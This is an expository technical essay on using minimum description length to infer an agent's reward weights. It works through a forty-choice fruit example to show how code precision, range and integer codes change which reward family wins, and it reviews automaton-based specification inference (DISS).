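# Crude and refined minimum description length for coding reward parameters

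## What is being coded and what is being chosen

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule of statistical inference. It holds, broadly, that the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of them (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). Any regularity in the data can be used to shorten their description, so a shorter description captures more regularity. Statisticians mostly use the principle to decide how complex a model should be, such as how many coefficients to give a curve. A curve with enough coefficients will pass through every point but predict the next one badly.

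The same rule can be used to infer what an agent wants from what it does. The data are then the agent's choices, and the candidate explanations are reward functions, which assign a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent values more. Roboticists call this task inverse reinforcement learning, and it is hard because behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who shows a robot, once, how to place a vase at the centre of a table. The person might want the vase at the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup.

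An analyst who applies MDL ranks candidate reward functions by counting bits, but reward functions can contain numbers that nobody can write out in full. For example, an apple might be worth 2.1972… to the agent, with digits that never end. The analyst has to decide how to code this value or find a way to avoid coding it. That decision changes the bit count, so it can change which reward function ranks first.

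### Code lengths and probabilities

A code assigns a codeword, which is a string of 0s and 1s, to every message that might be sent. The description length of a message is the number of bits in its codeword. The same message can have different description lengths under different codes, so the code must be stated.

MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can tell where each one stops. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01. Short codewords are scarce because using one rules out every longer codeword that starts with it. The Kraft inequality states this limit exactly. In any prefix code, the sum of 2^(−L) over all messages is at most 1, where L is the length of a message's codeword. Conversely, for any list of lengths that meets this condition, there is a prefix code with those lengths.

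Probabilities obey the same budget, since they too add up to 1. Each probability distribution P therefore has a matching code, with lengths

L(x) = −log₂ P(x),

and each code has a matching distribution. A message with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one with probability 0 costs infinitely many. Most of these lengths are not whole numbers, although real codewords have whole lengths. Writers on MDL ignore the difference, because a single codeword can cover a whole sequence of observations, and rounding then adds less than one bit to the total.

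In *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998) drop the usual assumption that data are a sample from some imagined population, which they say no one could verify. For them, a probability distribution expresses the regular features of the data. An analyst can therefore compute how many bits are needed to encode an agent's behaviour under some reward function without claiming that the agent represents that function internally.

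A saving in bits is still informative, because savings are rare. A record of 40 yes-or-no choices can take 2⁴⁰ forms, and the simplest code spends 40 bits on each. Any other code can shorten some records only by lengthening others. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, shows that no code can shorten more than a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences by more than k bits. For a saving of 10 bits, that is fewer than one record in a thousand. The bound holds only if the analyst fixes the code before seeing the data. Afterwards, anyone can assign the codeword 1 to the record that turned up, so the saving is uninformative.

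### From rewards to choices

A reward weight is a number that represents how much an agent values one feature of an outcome. Many reward functions multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. For example, Brown and colleagues have a robot score each place on a table by adding up one weighted term for every item already on the table. Each term shrinks as the distance from its item grows. A reward family is the set of all reward functions that have the same form and differ only in their weights.

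A reward function alone gives no probabilities, and without probabilities there are no code lengths. Suppose the analyst assumed that the agent always takes the better option. One refusal of an apple by an agent that values apples would then have probability 0, and the behaviour would cost infinitely many bits. Some allowance for inconsistency has to come in. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, on which the agent chooses better options more often, with log-odds equal to the reward difference divided by a noise level. For two options whose rewards differ by Δ, and a noise level τ, the probability of taking the better one is

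P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ)).

With τ at 1, a difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Brown and colleagues describe softmax as a common assumption and write it with a confidence parameter in place of 1/τ. Their robots act in sequences, so their formula uses the long-run reward that an action leads to. For one-off choices, this reduces to the reward of the option itself.

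The formula depends only on the ratio Δ/τ. A weight of 2.20 with a noise level of 1 yields the same probabilities as a weight of 4.40 with a noise level of 2, so the two cannot be distinguished however much behaviour is observed. Fixing τ at 1 by convention removes this ambiguity.

A two-part code can now describe what the agent did. The message first states a reward function and then states the choices, in a code matched to the probabilities which that reward function implies. Its length is

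L(reward) + L(behaviour given reward).

The receiver already knows the available options, the choice rule and the noise level, so the message doesn't need to encode them. A more elaborate reward function tends to increase the first term, the length of the function's own description, and reduce the second, the length of the choices encoded using that function. The analyst looks for the reward function that minimizes the sum.

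Grünwald argues that −log₂ P is the only reasonable code length for behaviour given a reward function. If an analyst gave hypothesis H different lengths, those lengths would match a rival hypothesis H′, by the correspondence between codes and probabilities. Data that came from H′ would then have the shortest description under the label H, and the analyst would keep choosing H however much data arrived. No comparable argument fixes L(reward). The analyst has to supply a code for reward functions, and the Kraft inequality only prevents giving short codewords to all of them.

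If an analyst treats 2^(−L(reward)) as the prior probability of a reward function, the reward function with the shortest two-part description has the highest posterior probability. Brown and colleagues use this Bayesian form with a uniform prior over rewards, and take either the most probable reward function or the average one as their estimate. A uniform prior on a continuous weight does not determine how many bits are needed to encode the weight until the analyst decides which values get a codeword.

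### Forty choices between fruit and no fruit

Suppose an agent makes 40 choices, each between two options. In 20 of them, the options are alike except that one adds an apple, and the agent takes the apple 18 times. In the other 20, one option adds a berry instead, and the agent takes the berry 12 times. The noise level is 1 throughout.

Two reward families are candidate explanations for this record. In the one-weight family, the reward is a single weight times the number of pieces of fruit. In the two-weight family, apples and berries have separate weights. The baseline is coin-flipping, where every weight is zero.

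Because the options in each choice differ by one piece of fruit, the reward difference is the weight of that fruit. Grünwald works through the equivalent problem for a biased coin, where the probability that makes a record of tosses most likely is the observed frequency. The best weight is therefore the natural logarithm of the observed odds. The agent took the fruit 30 times out of 40, which gives odds of 3 to 1, so the best weight for the one-weight family is ln 3 = 1.10. For the two-weight family, the odds are 9 to 1 for apples and 3 to 2 for berries, so the best weights are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln 1.5 = 0.41.

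A choice with probability P requires −log₂ P bits to encode. Under the two-weight fit, taking an apple has probability 0.9 and requires 0.15 bits, while refusing one has probability 0.1 and requires 3.32 bits. The eighteen apples taken and two refused add up to 9.38 bits. The two refusals account for about seven tenths of that total because they are much less probable. The berry choices require 19.42 bits, barely less than the 20 bits needed for fair coin flips, because an agent that takes berries 60% of the time is nearly unpredictable.

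| Hypothesis | Best weights | Chance of taking apple, berry | Bits for apple choices | Bits for berry choices | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 |
| One weight | 1.10 | 0.75, 0.75 | 11.47 | 20.98 | 32.45 |
| Two weights | 2.20 (apple), 0.41 (berry) | 0.90, 0.60 | 9.38 | 19.42 | 28.80 |

The one-weight fit does worse than coin-flipping on the berries. It has to use the same probability for both fruits, 0.75, which is too low for apples and too high for berries. It still saves 7.55 bits overall, because it saves more on the apples than it loses on the berries.

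The second weight saves a further 3.65 bits, about 2.09 from the apple choices and 1.56 from the berry choices. The record is therefore about 12.6 times as likely under the best two-weight reward function as under the best one-weight reward function. This is weaker evidence that the agent prefers apples to berries than it appears, because the two-weight family contains every one-weight reward function as the special case in which the two weights are equal. Its best fit is always at least as good, whatever the agent does. An analyst who went by fit alone would never choose the one-weight family, except in a tie, and would have no reason to stop at two weights. With a separate weight for each of the 40 choices, large and positive where the agent took the fruit and large and negative where it did not, the behaviour would take almost no bits to encode, but the reward function would only restate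 the record.

The first part of the code stops this slide. The figures of 32.45 and 28.80 bits leave out the bits needed to tell the receiver which weights to use, and the receiver cannot decode the choices without the weights. Barron and colleagues show that, for statistical models in general, the code length given by the best fit in a family can be computed once the record is known, but no valid code achieves it for every possible record. The total must therefore include some extra bits for the weights. The second weight shortens the code for the choices by 3.65 bits, so the two-weight family gives the shorter total only if that weight adds less than 3.65 bits to the rest of the description.

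### Rissanen's proposal and Grünwald's labels

The versions of MDL differ in how they set that charge. Jorma Rissanen observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the assumed model and its parameters. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed to minimise that number, and so to estimate the model's structure (a whole number, such as how many parameters it has) together with the parameter values. In the fruit example the structure is the number of weights. The method was a two-part code, which Barron and colleagues also trace to earlier work by Wallace and Boulton and call "the first and the crudest" of its kind. Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses "crude" for two-part methods in which the analyst codes the hypotheses in a way that seems reasonable but is ad hoc. In "refined" MDL the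 analyst designs the code by a minimax principle, which roughly means keeping the worst-case excess length as small as possible. When crude MDL is applied to reward functions, the analyst picks a code for them and chooses the reward function with the shortest two-part description. In refined MDL the analyst compares families of reward functions, using a single code built for each whole family, and never writes out the value of a weight.

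Grünwald introduced the term "crude" for teaching purposes and says in the tutorial that it is not standard. It also fits Rissanen's early papers poorly, because they already contained principles for designing the code. *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length* (Rissanen, 1983), for example, cuts the parameters off after a limited number of digits and optimises that precision. The distinction between crude and refined does not exactly match the one between two-part and one-part codes, since Grünwald's 2007 book counts a two-part code as refined if its design follows a minimax principle. Crude codes are not necessarily obsolete either. Grünwald and Roos describe the two-part code as the oldest of the family and still important in practice.

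Grünwald objects that L(reward) can be large under one sensible-looking crude code and small under another, so the choice risks becoming arbitrary. A partial defence is that, for a wide range of models, two-part selection eventually finds the candidate that generated the data, if there is one, under any code that gives it a finite length and stays fixed as the data grow. But how much data this takes depends on the code, and an analyst with only 40 choices cannot rely on having enough. A gap of 3.65 bits is small enough that two reasonable codes could lead to different selections.

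A further objection is that two-part codes are wasteful, which is a defect in a method that aims for brevity. A two-part code reserves a codeword for every pairing of a reward function with a record of behaviour, but the shortest description of each record uses only one pairing, so the other codewords go unused. Grünwald shows that there are other codes that are never longer and sometimes strictly shorter.

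### Three things "which reward function?" can mean

So far "choosing a reward function" has covered several tasks, and an answer to one of them may leave the others open.

Someone may want to know which family describes the agent, which here means whether it distinguishes apples from berries at all. Grünwald calls this model selection. The families give fairly similar predictions for the recorded choices, so the answer matters most for situations outside the record. For example, none of the 40 recorded choices was between an apple and a berry. An agent that values all fruit alike should split such choices evenly. If the weights are 2.20 for apples and 0.41 for berries, the difference of 1.79 gives odds of 6 to 1 for the apple under the softmax rule, or a probability of about 86%.

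The question may instead be which weights within the family are the agent's. Grünwald calls this point hypothesis selection, where a point hypothesis is one fully specified member of a family. A researcher who only wants to know whether the agent tells fruits apart doesn't need the weights, but a robot that shops for the agent does. Crude MDL answers both questions in one step, since the analyst selects a complete reward function and then identifies the smallest family that contains it. The refined comparison gives the analyst only a family, so the analyst has to estimate the weights separately.

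Different reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour in the situation studied, so the analyst still has to choose which one to report. Adding 5 to the reward of every outcome leaves the differences between them unchanged, and a weight for pears, which were never on offer, can take any value. Brown and colleagues note that infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy. Fixing the noise level rules out some of them. Doubling all the weights makes no difference to a perfect maximiser, but it would raise this agent's chance of taking an apple from 90% to almost 99%. Fixing the noise level does not determine the added constant or the pear weight. At the best-fitting apple and berry weights, every variant that differs only in these two respects describes the 40 choices in the same 28.80 bits, so under a two-part code any preference among them comes entirely from L(reward),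 the term for which the analyst chose the code.

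## Writing reward weights at a chosen precision

The simplest way to charge for a weight is to round it and count the digits. Grünwald does this with polynomials, writing each coefficient with a certain number of bits, and an analyst can treat a reward function in the same way:

1. Fix a range for the weights, say −4 to 4.
2. Choose a precision of d bits and divide the range into 2^d cells of equal width.
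3. Let the midpoint of each cell stand for all the weights in it. Naming a cell takes d bits, so a reward function with k weights takes kd bits.
4. For every reward function on this grid, work out how many bits the agent's choices need.
5. Add the two lengths and keep the reward function with the smallest total.

At two bits per weight, the grid cells are 2 wide and the only available weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The one-weight family loses little, because its best weight for the 40 fruit choices, 1.10, happens to be close to 1. The choices take 32.50 bits with a weight of 1 and 32.45 with the exact weight. The two-weight family loses more. Its best weights are 2.20 for apples and 0.41 for berries, which become 3 and 1 on the grid, and the choices then take 30.64 bits instead of 28.80. Adding 2 bits for one weight and 4 bits for two gives totals of 34.50 bits for the one-weight family and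 34.64 for the two-weight family.

| Bits per weight | Cell width | One weight | Choices + weight | Apple, berry weights | Choices + weights | Shorter total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 32.50 + 2 = 34.50 | 3, 1 | 30.64 + 4 = 34.64 | One weight |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 33.26 + 3 = 36.26 | 2.5, 0.5 | 28.94 + 6 = 34.94 | Two weights |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 32.57 + 4 = 36.57 | 2.25, 0.25 | 28.89 + 8 = 36.89 | One weight |
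| 8 | 0.03 | 1.11 | 32.45 + 8 = 40.45 | 2.20, 0.39 | 28.80 + 16 = 44.80 | One weight |

As precision increases, the winner changes from one weight to two and back again. The return to one weight would happen on any grid, because each extra bit of precision adds one more bit to the two-weight family's total than to the one-weight family's, while the second weight can save only about 3.65 bits at any precision. The switch to two weights at three bits depends more on where the grid values happen to fall. The nearest value to 1.10 on that grid is 1.5, so the one-weight family fits worse than it did on the coarser grid, while 2.5 and 0.5 fit the apple and berry choices well. If the agent's habits were slightly different, the grid would favor two weights at a different precision.

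The selected weights also change with the precision. At two, three and four bits, the two-weight code makes an apple worth 3, 5 and 9 berries. The difference between the two weights is 2 every time, so all three reward functions predict that an agent offered one apple or one berry takes the apple 88% of the time. But their predictions differ for larger trades. When the choice is between one apple and four berries, the chance that the agent takes the apple is 27% with the two-bit weights, 62% with the three-bit weights and 78% with the four-bit weights, compared with 64% with the unrounded weights.

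Sometimes the problem itself suggests a precision. In *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, a survey of model selection, Lanterman (2000) cites researchers who located points in an image to within about the distance between neighbouring pixels. Reward weights have no equivalent of pixel spacing. An analyst can derive a precision from how sharply the fit worsens as a weight moves away from its best value, but in the crude procedure the analyst simply picks d.

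### Different precision for different weights

The analyst can write the two weights at different precisions. The apple choices are lopsided and carry a good deal of information about the apple weight, while the berry choices are close to even. Suppose the analyst uses one bit for the apple weight and none for the berry weight. One bit divides the range into two cells with midpoints −2 and 2, and the apple weight is written as 2. With no bits, the whole range is one cell, so the berry weight is written as its midpoint, 0. The apple choices then take 9.43 bits and the berry choices 20. Adding the one bit for the apple weight gives a total of 30.43 bits, about 4 bits less than the lowest total in the table.

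The receiver still has to know how many bits to read for each weight. A simple way to state this is a unary code, which writes a 1 for each bit of precision and then a 0 to stop. One bit of precision is written as 10 and zero bits as 0, so the two statements add 3 bits and bring the total to 33.43. The totals in the table don't include a statement of precision. Adding one in the same unary code raises the lowest total from 34.50 to 37.50, so the uneven code is still about 4 bits shorter.

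The selected agent values apples at 2 and is indifferent to berries, even though it took 12 berries out of 20. Even the best berry weight saves only 0.58 bits, so using a whole bit to write that weight makes the total description longer. This is sensible as compression. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time, so the record is weak evidence that the agent likes berries. But it is no positive evidence of indifference either. The berry weight is zero because the range is symmetric about zero, which lets zero be written with no bits.

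### The range

If the analyst assumes that nobody dislikes fruit and uses a range of 0 to 4, the value that needs no bits is 2. With that weight, the apples take 9.43 bits, but the berries would take 26.75. Using one bit to set the berry weight to 1 now shortens the total, which is 34.01 bits with unary statements of precision. The selected agent values a berry at half an apple, whereas under the symmetric range it did not value berries at all, even though the record of choices is the same.

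Widening the range has a more predictable effect. Doubling the range at the same cell width adds one bit per weight, which hurts the family with more weights. With cells 1 wide and a range of −4 to 4, two weights win with 34.94 bits, against 36.26 for one weight. A range of −8 to 8 narrows the gap to 36.94 bits for two weights and 37.26 for one. From −16 to 16, one weight wins with 38.26 bits, against 38.94 for two. The extra cells all lie in regions that fit the record poorly, but they still lengthen the code because the receiver has to be able to tell the cells apart.

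A narrow range is also risky, because the analyst's choice of upper limit can determine the selected weight. If the agent had taken all 20 apples, a larger weight would always fit better, so the selected apple weight would be the highest midpoint on the grid.

### The coordinates

In this example each weight fixes one probability, the chance of taking that fruit, so the analyst could divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal cells instead of dividing the weight itself. The analyst could also divide the logarithm of the weight, so that neighbouring values differ by a constant ratio. This grid needs an extra bit for the sign, because negative weights have no real logarithm, and it cannot represent zero. The next table compares the three grids, with two bits for each grid value.

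| Equal cells in | Range | One-weight total | Two-weight total | Apple, berry weights implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −4 to 4 | 34.50 | 34.64 | 3, 1 |
| Log of the weight, plus a sign bit | 1/4 to 4 | 35.96 | 35.25 | 2.83, 0.35 |
| Probability of taking the fruit | 0 to 1 | 36.49 | 32.92 | 1.95, 0.51 |

Dividing the probability scale into equal cells favours two weights by more than 3.5 bits, whereas dividing the weight scale into equal cells slightly favours one. The probabilities available with equal probability cells are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Two of these are close to the observed rates of 0.9 for apples and 0.6 for berries, but none is close to the pooled rate of 0.75. At one bit of precision, 0.75 is one of the available probabilities, so one weight is favoured, with a total of 33.45 bits against 34.45 for two.

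In one of his worked codes for Markov chains, a type of random sequence, Grünwald removes this kind of luck by giving codewords only to values that could fit best. If the receiver knows that there are 40 choices, the best-fitting probability for the one-weight family must be one of 41 fractions, from 0/40 to 40/40, and stating it takes log₂ 41 = 5.36 bits. The two-weight family has 21 possible fractions for each fruit, which takes 8.78 bits in all. The fit is now exact, and the totals are 37.81 bits for one weight and 37.58 for two. This code also works for an agent that takes every apple. But as Grünwald points out, it is too fine. Adjacent fractions are so close together that it is hard to tell them apart from the record, and a coarser grid would give shorter totals.

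### Stating the number of weights and the precision

So far the totals have mostly assumed that the receiver knows how many weights to expect and how long each one is. When the weights share one precision, a complete description of the reward function takes

L(reward) = kd + L(k) + L(d),

where L(k) and L(d) are the lengths of the codewords for two positive whole numbers. There is no largest whole number, so the analyst cannot give them all codewords of equal length.

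Grünwald's tutorial offers a simple prefix code for this job. The sender writes a run of 0s to show how many digits are coming, then a 1, then the number itself, which takes about 2 log₂ n + 1 bits for a number n. Rissanen proposed a more economical one in 1983, the universal code for the integers. Its length is

log₂ n + log₂ log₂ n + log₂ log₂ log₂ n + … + log₂ c,

with only the positive terms counted and c about 2.865. The idea behind it is to state the length of the number, then the length of that length, and so on. According to Lanterman, Rissanen derived it from a worst-case problem. The numbers come from an unknown probability distribution, and the code should keep its average length as small as possible relative to the shortest average achievable, whichever distribution it is.

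The two integer codes differ by only a fraction of a bit on small numbers, but that is enough to change how many weights are selected. Grünwald's simple code uses 1 bit to encode "one weight" and 3 bits to encode "two weights", while Rissanen's uses 1.52 and 2.52. At three bits of precision, the simple code gives totals of 37.26 bits for one weight and 37.94 for two, so it selects one weight. Rissanen's code gives 37.78 and 37.46, so it selects two. These totals leave out the bits needed to state d, which are the same for one weight and two. If the analyst can vary the shared precision and counts the bits needed to state it, both codes select a single weight of 1, written with two bits. With Rissanen's code, the total is then 38.54 bits, compared with 39.68 for the best pair of weights.

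Rissanen also used the integer code on the parameters themselves, dividing each by its precision to get a whole number and encoding that number. An analyst who does this with reward weights no longer needs a range, but strong preferences then take more bits than weak ones, rather than the same number. With a spacing of 0.5, a weight of 1 becomes the number 2 and takes 2.52 bits, while a weight of 4 becomes 8 and takes 6.77 bits, not counting the sign. Lanterman considers the scheme most natural where setting a parameter to zero gives a simpler model, because zero is then an obvious place to start counting. Reward weights meet this condition, since a weight of zero means the agent does not care about that feature.

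Stating the precision could also start a regress. If the cell width may be any real number, the sender has to round it before sending it, then state how finely they rounded, and so on. Lanterman describes how Chris Wallace and P. R. Freeman met this problem in Wallace's minimum message length, which is closely related to MDL. They argued that the effect is small, and then avoided it by using a cell width that depends on the parameter and not on the data. Stating the precision as a whole number of bits, d, avoids the regress more simply, because one finite codeword states d exactly.

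### Charging for the noise level

All these calculations hold the noise level at 1. If the analyst instead fits the noise level to the record and treats it as part of the choice rule rather than the reward, the reward can be just the number of pieces of fruit, with no weight to write. At a noise level of 0.91, the agent has a 75% chance of taking any fruit on offer, and the description takes 32.45 bits, less than with either family when the weight was divided into equal cells. This saving is not real, because the noise level has replaced the weight as the fitted number and the total leaves out the bits needed to write it.

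The two-weight family can use the same trick on one of its two numbers, so the trick distorts the comparison between families less than the comparison with coin-flipping. An agent that took fruit 22 times out of 40 would be classed as liking fruit because of a saving of 0.29 bits over coin-flipping. The opposite mistake is to count bits for the noise level and every weight, when one of those numbers is redundant.

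### Arbitrary lengths and prior judgement

A single bit is enough to demonstrate Grünwald's complaint that L(reward) can be made long or short at will. Putting a 1 in front of every codeword in the code with two bits per weight frees the codeword 0, which the analyst can give to any reward function. If the best-fitting pair, 2.20 and 0.41, gets it, that pair wins with a total of 29.80 bits, against 35.50 for the best one-weight reward function. If the single weight 1.10 gets it, that weight wins with 33.45 bits, against 35.64 for the best pair. Both are valid prefix codes, and in each the codeword for every other reward function is one bit longer, however many there are.

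The usual defence of a code fixed in advance is that it records what the analyst believed, so it is not arbitrary. A one-bit codeword amounts to a prior probability of one half, so an analyst who assigns it to one exact pair of weights before seeing any choices makes a bold claim that others can dispute. Wallace (1996), in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators*, unapologetically calls the method Bayesian. Wallace and Freeman, in a passage that Lanterman quotes, hold that prior information always exists and that there is "no easy substitute for thinking what it is". Rissanen disagreed. He thought it meaningful to speak of nearly complete ignorance about a parameter, and designed the integer code for that situation.

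For reward weights, the defence works only if the analyst chose the grid to match a belief about the weights. Read literally, the two-bit grid assigns equal probability to an apple being worth −3, −1, 1 or 3, and rules out every other value. A more charitable reading is that each midpoint stands for its cell, so the analyst considers all weights between −4 and 4 equally likely. An analyst could also reasonably consider all choice probabilities equally likely, and at two bits these two views lead to different selections. If the analyst chose the weight grid because it was easy to program, and holds neither view, the code lengths reflect that convenience rather than a belief about the weights.

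Choosing the precision after seeing the record weakens the defence further. Lanterman observes that the length of the parameter's codeword then depends on the data, and he finds a prior that depends on the data "an uncomfortable one at best". Encoding the precision d as well solves this problem, because the code then covers every precision with lengths fixed before the analyst sees the record. The analyst only looks up which codeword gives the shortest total.

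### A crude code at work: Demonstration Informed Specification Search

The closest thing to a working crude code for rewards comes from robotics, and it uses nearly all its bits to describe the reward's structure. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) infer a task from one or two demonstrations. The task is a rule that a path either satisfies or breaks, and the agent earns a fixed reward for satisfying it and nothing otherwise. The rule is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a few internal states that reads the sequence of tiles the agent visits and then accepts or rejects it. These states let the rule depend on history, as in "after getting wet, dry off before recharging".

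Their method, DISS for short, looks for the automaton that minimises

size + θ × surprise.

Size is the length of a binary encoding of the automaton, which lists the number of states, the accepting states and the transitions between states. The transitions take up most of that length. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations, for an agent that pursues the task with softmax-like inconsistency. The researchers set θ to 1, so the sum resembles a two-part code, but it mixes units because they measure size in bits and surprise in natural logarithms. A total in bits would need θ = 1.44, so their setting penalizes a complicated task slightly more, relative to the behaviour it explains, than a two-part code would.

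DISS does not count the bits needed to encode one of the model's parameters, which its forerunner, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), calls the rationality coefficient. As it rises, the agent comes closer to acting optimally. In DISS it equals the reward for completing the task, so it acts as a reward weight with the noise level fixed at 1. The theory allows the analyst to adjust it for each candidate task until the agent succeeds with a chosen probability, without adding to the description length. In the experiments, the researchers fixed it at 10 because they had so few demonstrations. They report nearly identical results when they tuned it to each task to bring the success rate as close as possible to 80%, which is some reassurance that the uncounted parameter was not driving the results.

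The test world was an 8 by 8 grid with lava, water, drying tiles and recharging tiles, where wind pushed the agent downwards with probability 1/32 at each step. The true task was to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, drying off first if wet. In one demonstration, the agent slips into the water and then detours to a drying tile. If the task were only to avoid lava and recharge, this detour would be surprising and so take many bits to encode. An automaton that includes the drying rule takes more bits to write but makes the detour expected. The second fruit weight involves the same tradeoff, but with a number instead of a rule.

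There are infinitely many automata and no gradient to follow between them, so most of the paper is about the search. DISS proposes a small automaton, finds a path that would make the demonstrations less surprising if the task treated that path differently, adds it to a list of labelled examples, and proposes another automaton that agrees with the list. In the harder of two experiments, DISS received two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four tile colours. In the other, it received one unfinished demonstration and was told that the task involved avoiding lava and recharging. The researchers compared DISS with a search that lists automata in order of size, and with a version of DISS that picks at random where to depart from the demonstrations.

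DISS found automata with lower totals than either alternative in both experiments, and in the easier one it needed fewer than six iterations to find a probable automaton. It learned the drying rule both times. In the harder experiment it took 542 seconds, compared with 617 for the ordered list and 764 for the random version. In the easier one it took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for the ordered list and 464 for the random version. The results show that the search is efficient, but because they come from a single small world with one true task, they give little evidence of how often a code of this kind recovers the right reward.

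The automata that DISS selected differed from the true one in ways that the demonstrations could not reveal, given the grid and the 15-step planning horizon. Many of the alternatives had exactly the same total. When coding the labelled examples, the researchers also deleted the blank tiles and merged repeated colours into one, which steers the search away from any task that involves counting. A task such as visiting three water tiles in a row would be hard to describe in this code.

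The direct successor, *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), brings in prior knowledge through language. It gives a language model a written description of the task and asks whether particular sequences of tiles are acceptable, allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". DISS supplies further labels from the demonstrations. In the running example, the description leaves out the drying rule, and neither the description nor the demonstrations alone consistently recovered the right automaton. Allowing "unsure" improved the results, because without it the model tended to invent answers that the description did not support. The researchers note that, from DISS's perspective, the description indirectly restricts the set of candidate tasks, so it partly serves the purpose of a code for hypotheses in crude MDL.

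Related work has also addressed the ambiguity through the choice of data. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn reward machines, which are automata that record the memory a multi-stage task requires. They do this without observing rewards, labels or the machine's internal states. They establish which trajectories are sufficient to learn the machine, and in an active version they request extensions of particular trajectories to reduce the data needed.

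## Calculating the best precision

In the crude procedure the analyst chooses the precision, and in the fruit example that choice determines which family wins. The analyst can instead calculate the precision that gives the shortest total description on average for a given amount of behaviour. This precision is a compromise, because narrower cells take more bits to name and wider cells worsen the fit. Wallace and Freeman derived it in 1987, and *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling* (Grünwald, Kontkanen and colleagues, 1998) retraces their derivation.

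### Cell width against fit

The formulas are simplest in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits. If the allowed weights cover a range of width R and neighbouring values are s apart, the range divides into R/s cells, and specifying one of them takes ln(R/s) nats.

Rounding the weight also lengthens the description of the choices. The Fisher information, I, measures how sharply the fit falls, on average, as a weight moves away from its best value. Close to that value the loss grows with the square of the distance, so a stated weight that is off by u costs about ½Iu² extra nats. How large u is depends on where in its cell the best weight happens to lie. If every position is equally likely, u ranges evenly from −s/2 to s/2 and its square averages s²/12, which makes the average loss s²I/24. On top of the best fit, then, the weight adds

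ln(R/s) + s²I/24 nats.

As the cells widen, the first term falls at the rate 1/s and the second rises at the rate sI/12. The total is least where the two rates are equal:

s² = 12/I.

At this spacing, rounding adds half a nat, or 0.72 bits, to the code length, whatever the value of the information. The rest of the length added by the parameter is used to specify its cell.

The standard error of an estimated weight is roughly 1/√I, so the best spacing is about three and a half standard errors. The spacing can be this coarse because two weights in the same cell fit the record almost equally well, and a finer grid would use more bits to distinguish them. Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Introduction to minimum message length inference*, call the cell an "uncertainty region" and note that a flatter fit makes it larger.

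Small errors in cell width add little to the description length. Cells half the best width add 0.46 bits per weight, and cells 50% too wide add 0.32. Doubling the width adds 1.16 bits, because the loss of fit grows with the square of the width while the bits saved on naming a cell grow only with its logarithm.

### Half a logarithm per weight

Information accumulates with every choice. If each of n choices contributes i on average, then I = ni, and naming the cell takes

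½ log₂ n + log₂ R + ½ log₂(i/12) bits.

Only the first term grows with the record. Quadrupling the number of choices halves the best spacing, which adds one bit per weight. *Optimal Work Extraction and the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2020) makes the same point in terms of estimation, where N observations fix a parameter to within about 1/√N and so give ½ ln N nats of information about it. The code that has a codeword for every possible fraction of fruit taken uses steps of 1/n and needs about log₂ n bits per weight, twice as many.

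Rissanen proved in 1984 that this number of bits is close to the minimum possible. According to the summary in *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation*, no prefix code, except in special cases, can have an average length below the entropy of the data plus ½ log₂ n bits for each parameter.

Many analysts keep the ½ log₂ n term and drop the constants, which gives the same formula as the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models. This shortcut is risky with 40 choices because it leaves unclear whether n is 40 for every weight or 20 for a weight that affects only half the choices. If n is 40 for every weight, the total is 35.11 bits with one fruit weight and 34.12 bits with two. Using n = 20 for each of the two weights lowers the second total to 33.12 bits, which increases the margin from about one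 bit to about two.

### The spacing for apples and berries

Under the softmax rule with a noise level of 1, each choice about one piece of fruit contributes p(1 − p) to the information about that fruit's weight, where p is the chance that the agent takes it, so n such choices contribute n·p(1 − p). At the best-fitting weights, this gives the following spacings on a range from −4 to 4.

| Weight | Choices | Chance of taking fruit | Information | Best spacing | Bits to name the cell | Bits lost by rounding |
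|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 40 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 0.72 |
| Apple | 20 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 2.58 | 1.63 | 0.72 |
| Berry | 20 | 0.60 | 4.8 | 1.58 | 2.34 | 0.72 |

The one-weight family needs 32.45 bits for the choices and 3.38 for its weight, a total of 35.83. The two-weight family needs 28.80 bits for the choices and 5.41 for its weights, a total of 34.21. The second total is 1.62 bits shorter because adding a weight removes 3.65 bits from the code for the choices and adds only 2.03 to the code for the weights.

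The apple weight takes fewer bits than the berry weight, even though the agent's behaviour towards apples is much more regular. This is because softmax probabilities level off. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 moves the chance of taking the fruit from 50% to 73%, and 20 choices may well be enough to detect the difference. Raising it from 3 to 4 moves the chance only from 95% to 98%, and most records of 20 choices would look much the same under either weight. An agent that almost always takes apples has clearly shown that it likes them, but not how much. If it had taken 19 of the 20, the best spacing would have been 3.55, with barely more than two cells in the whole range.

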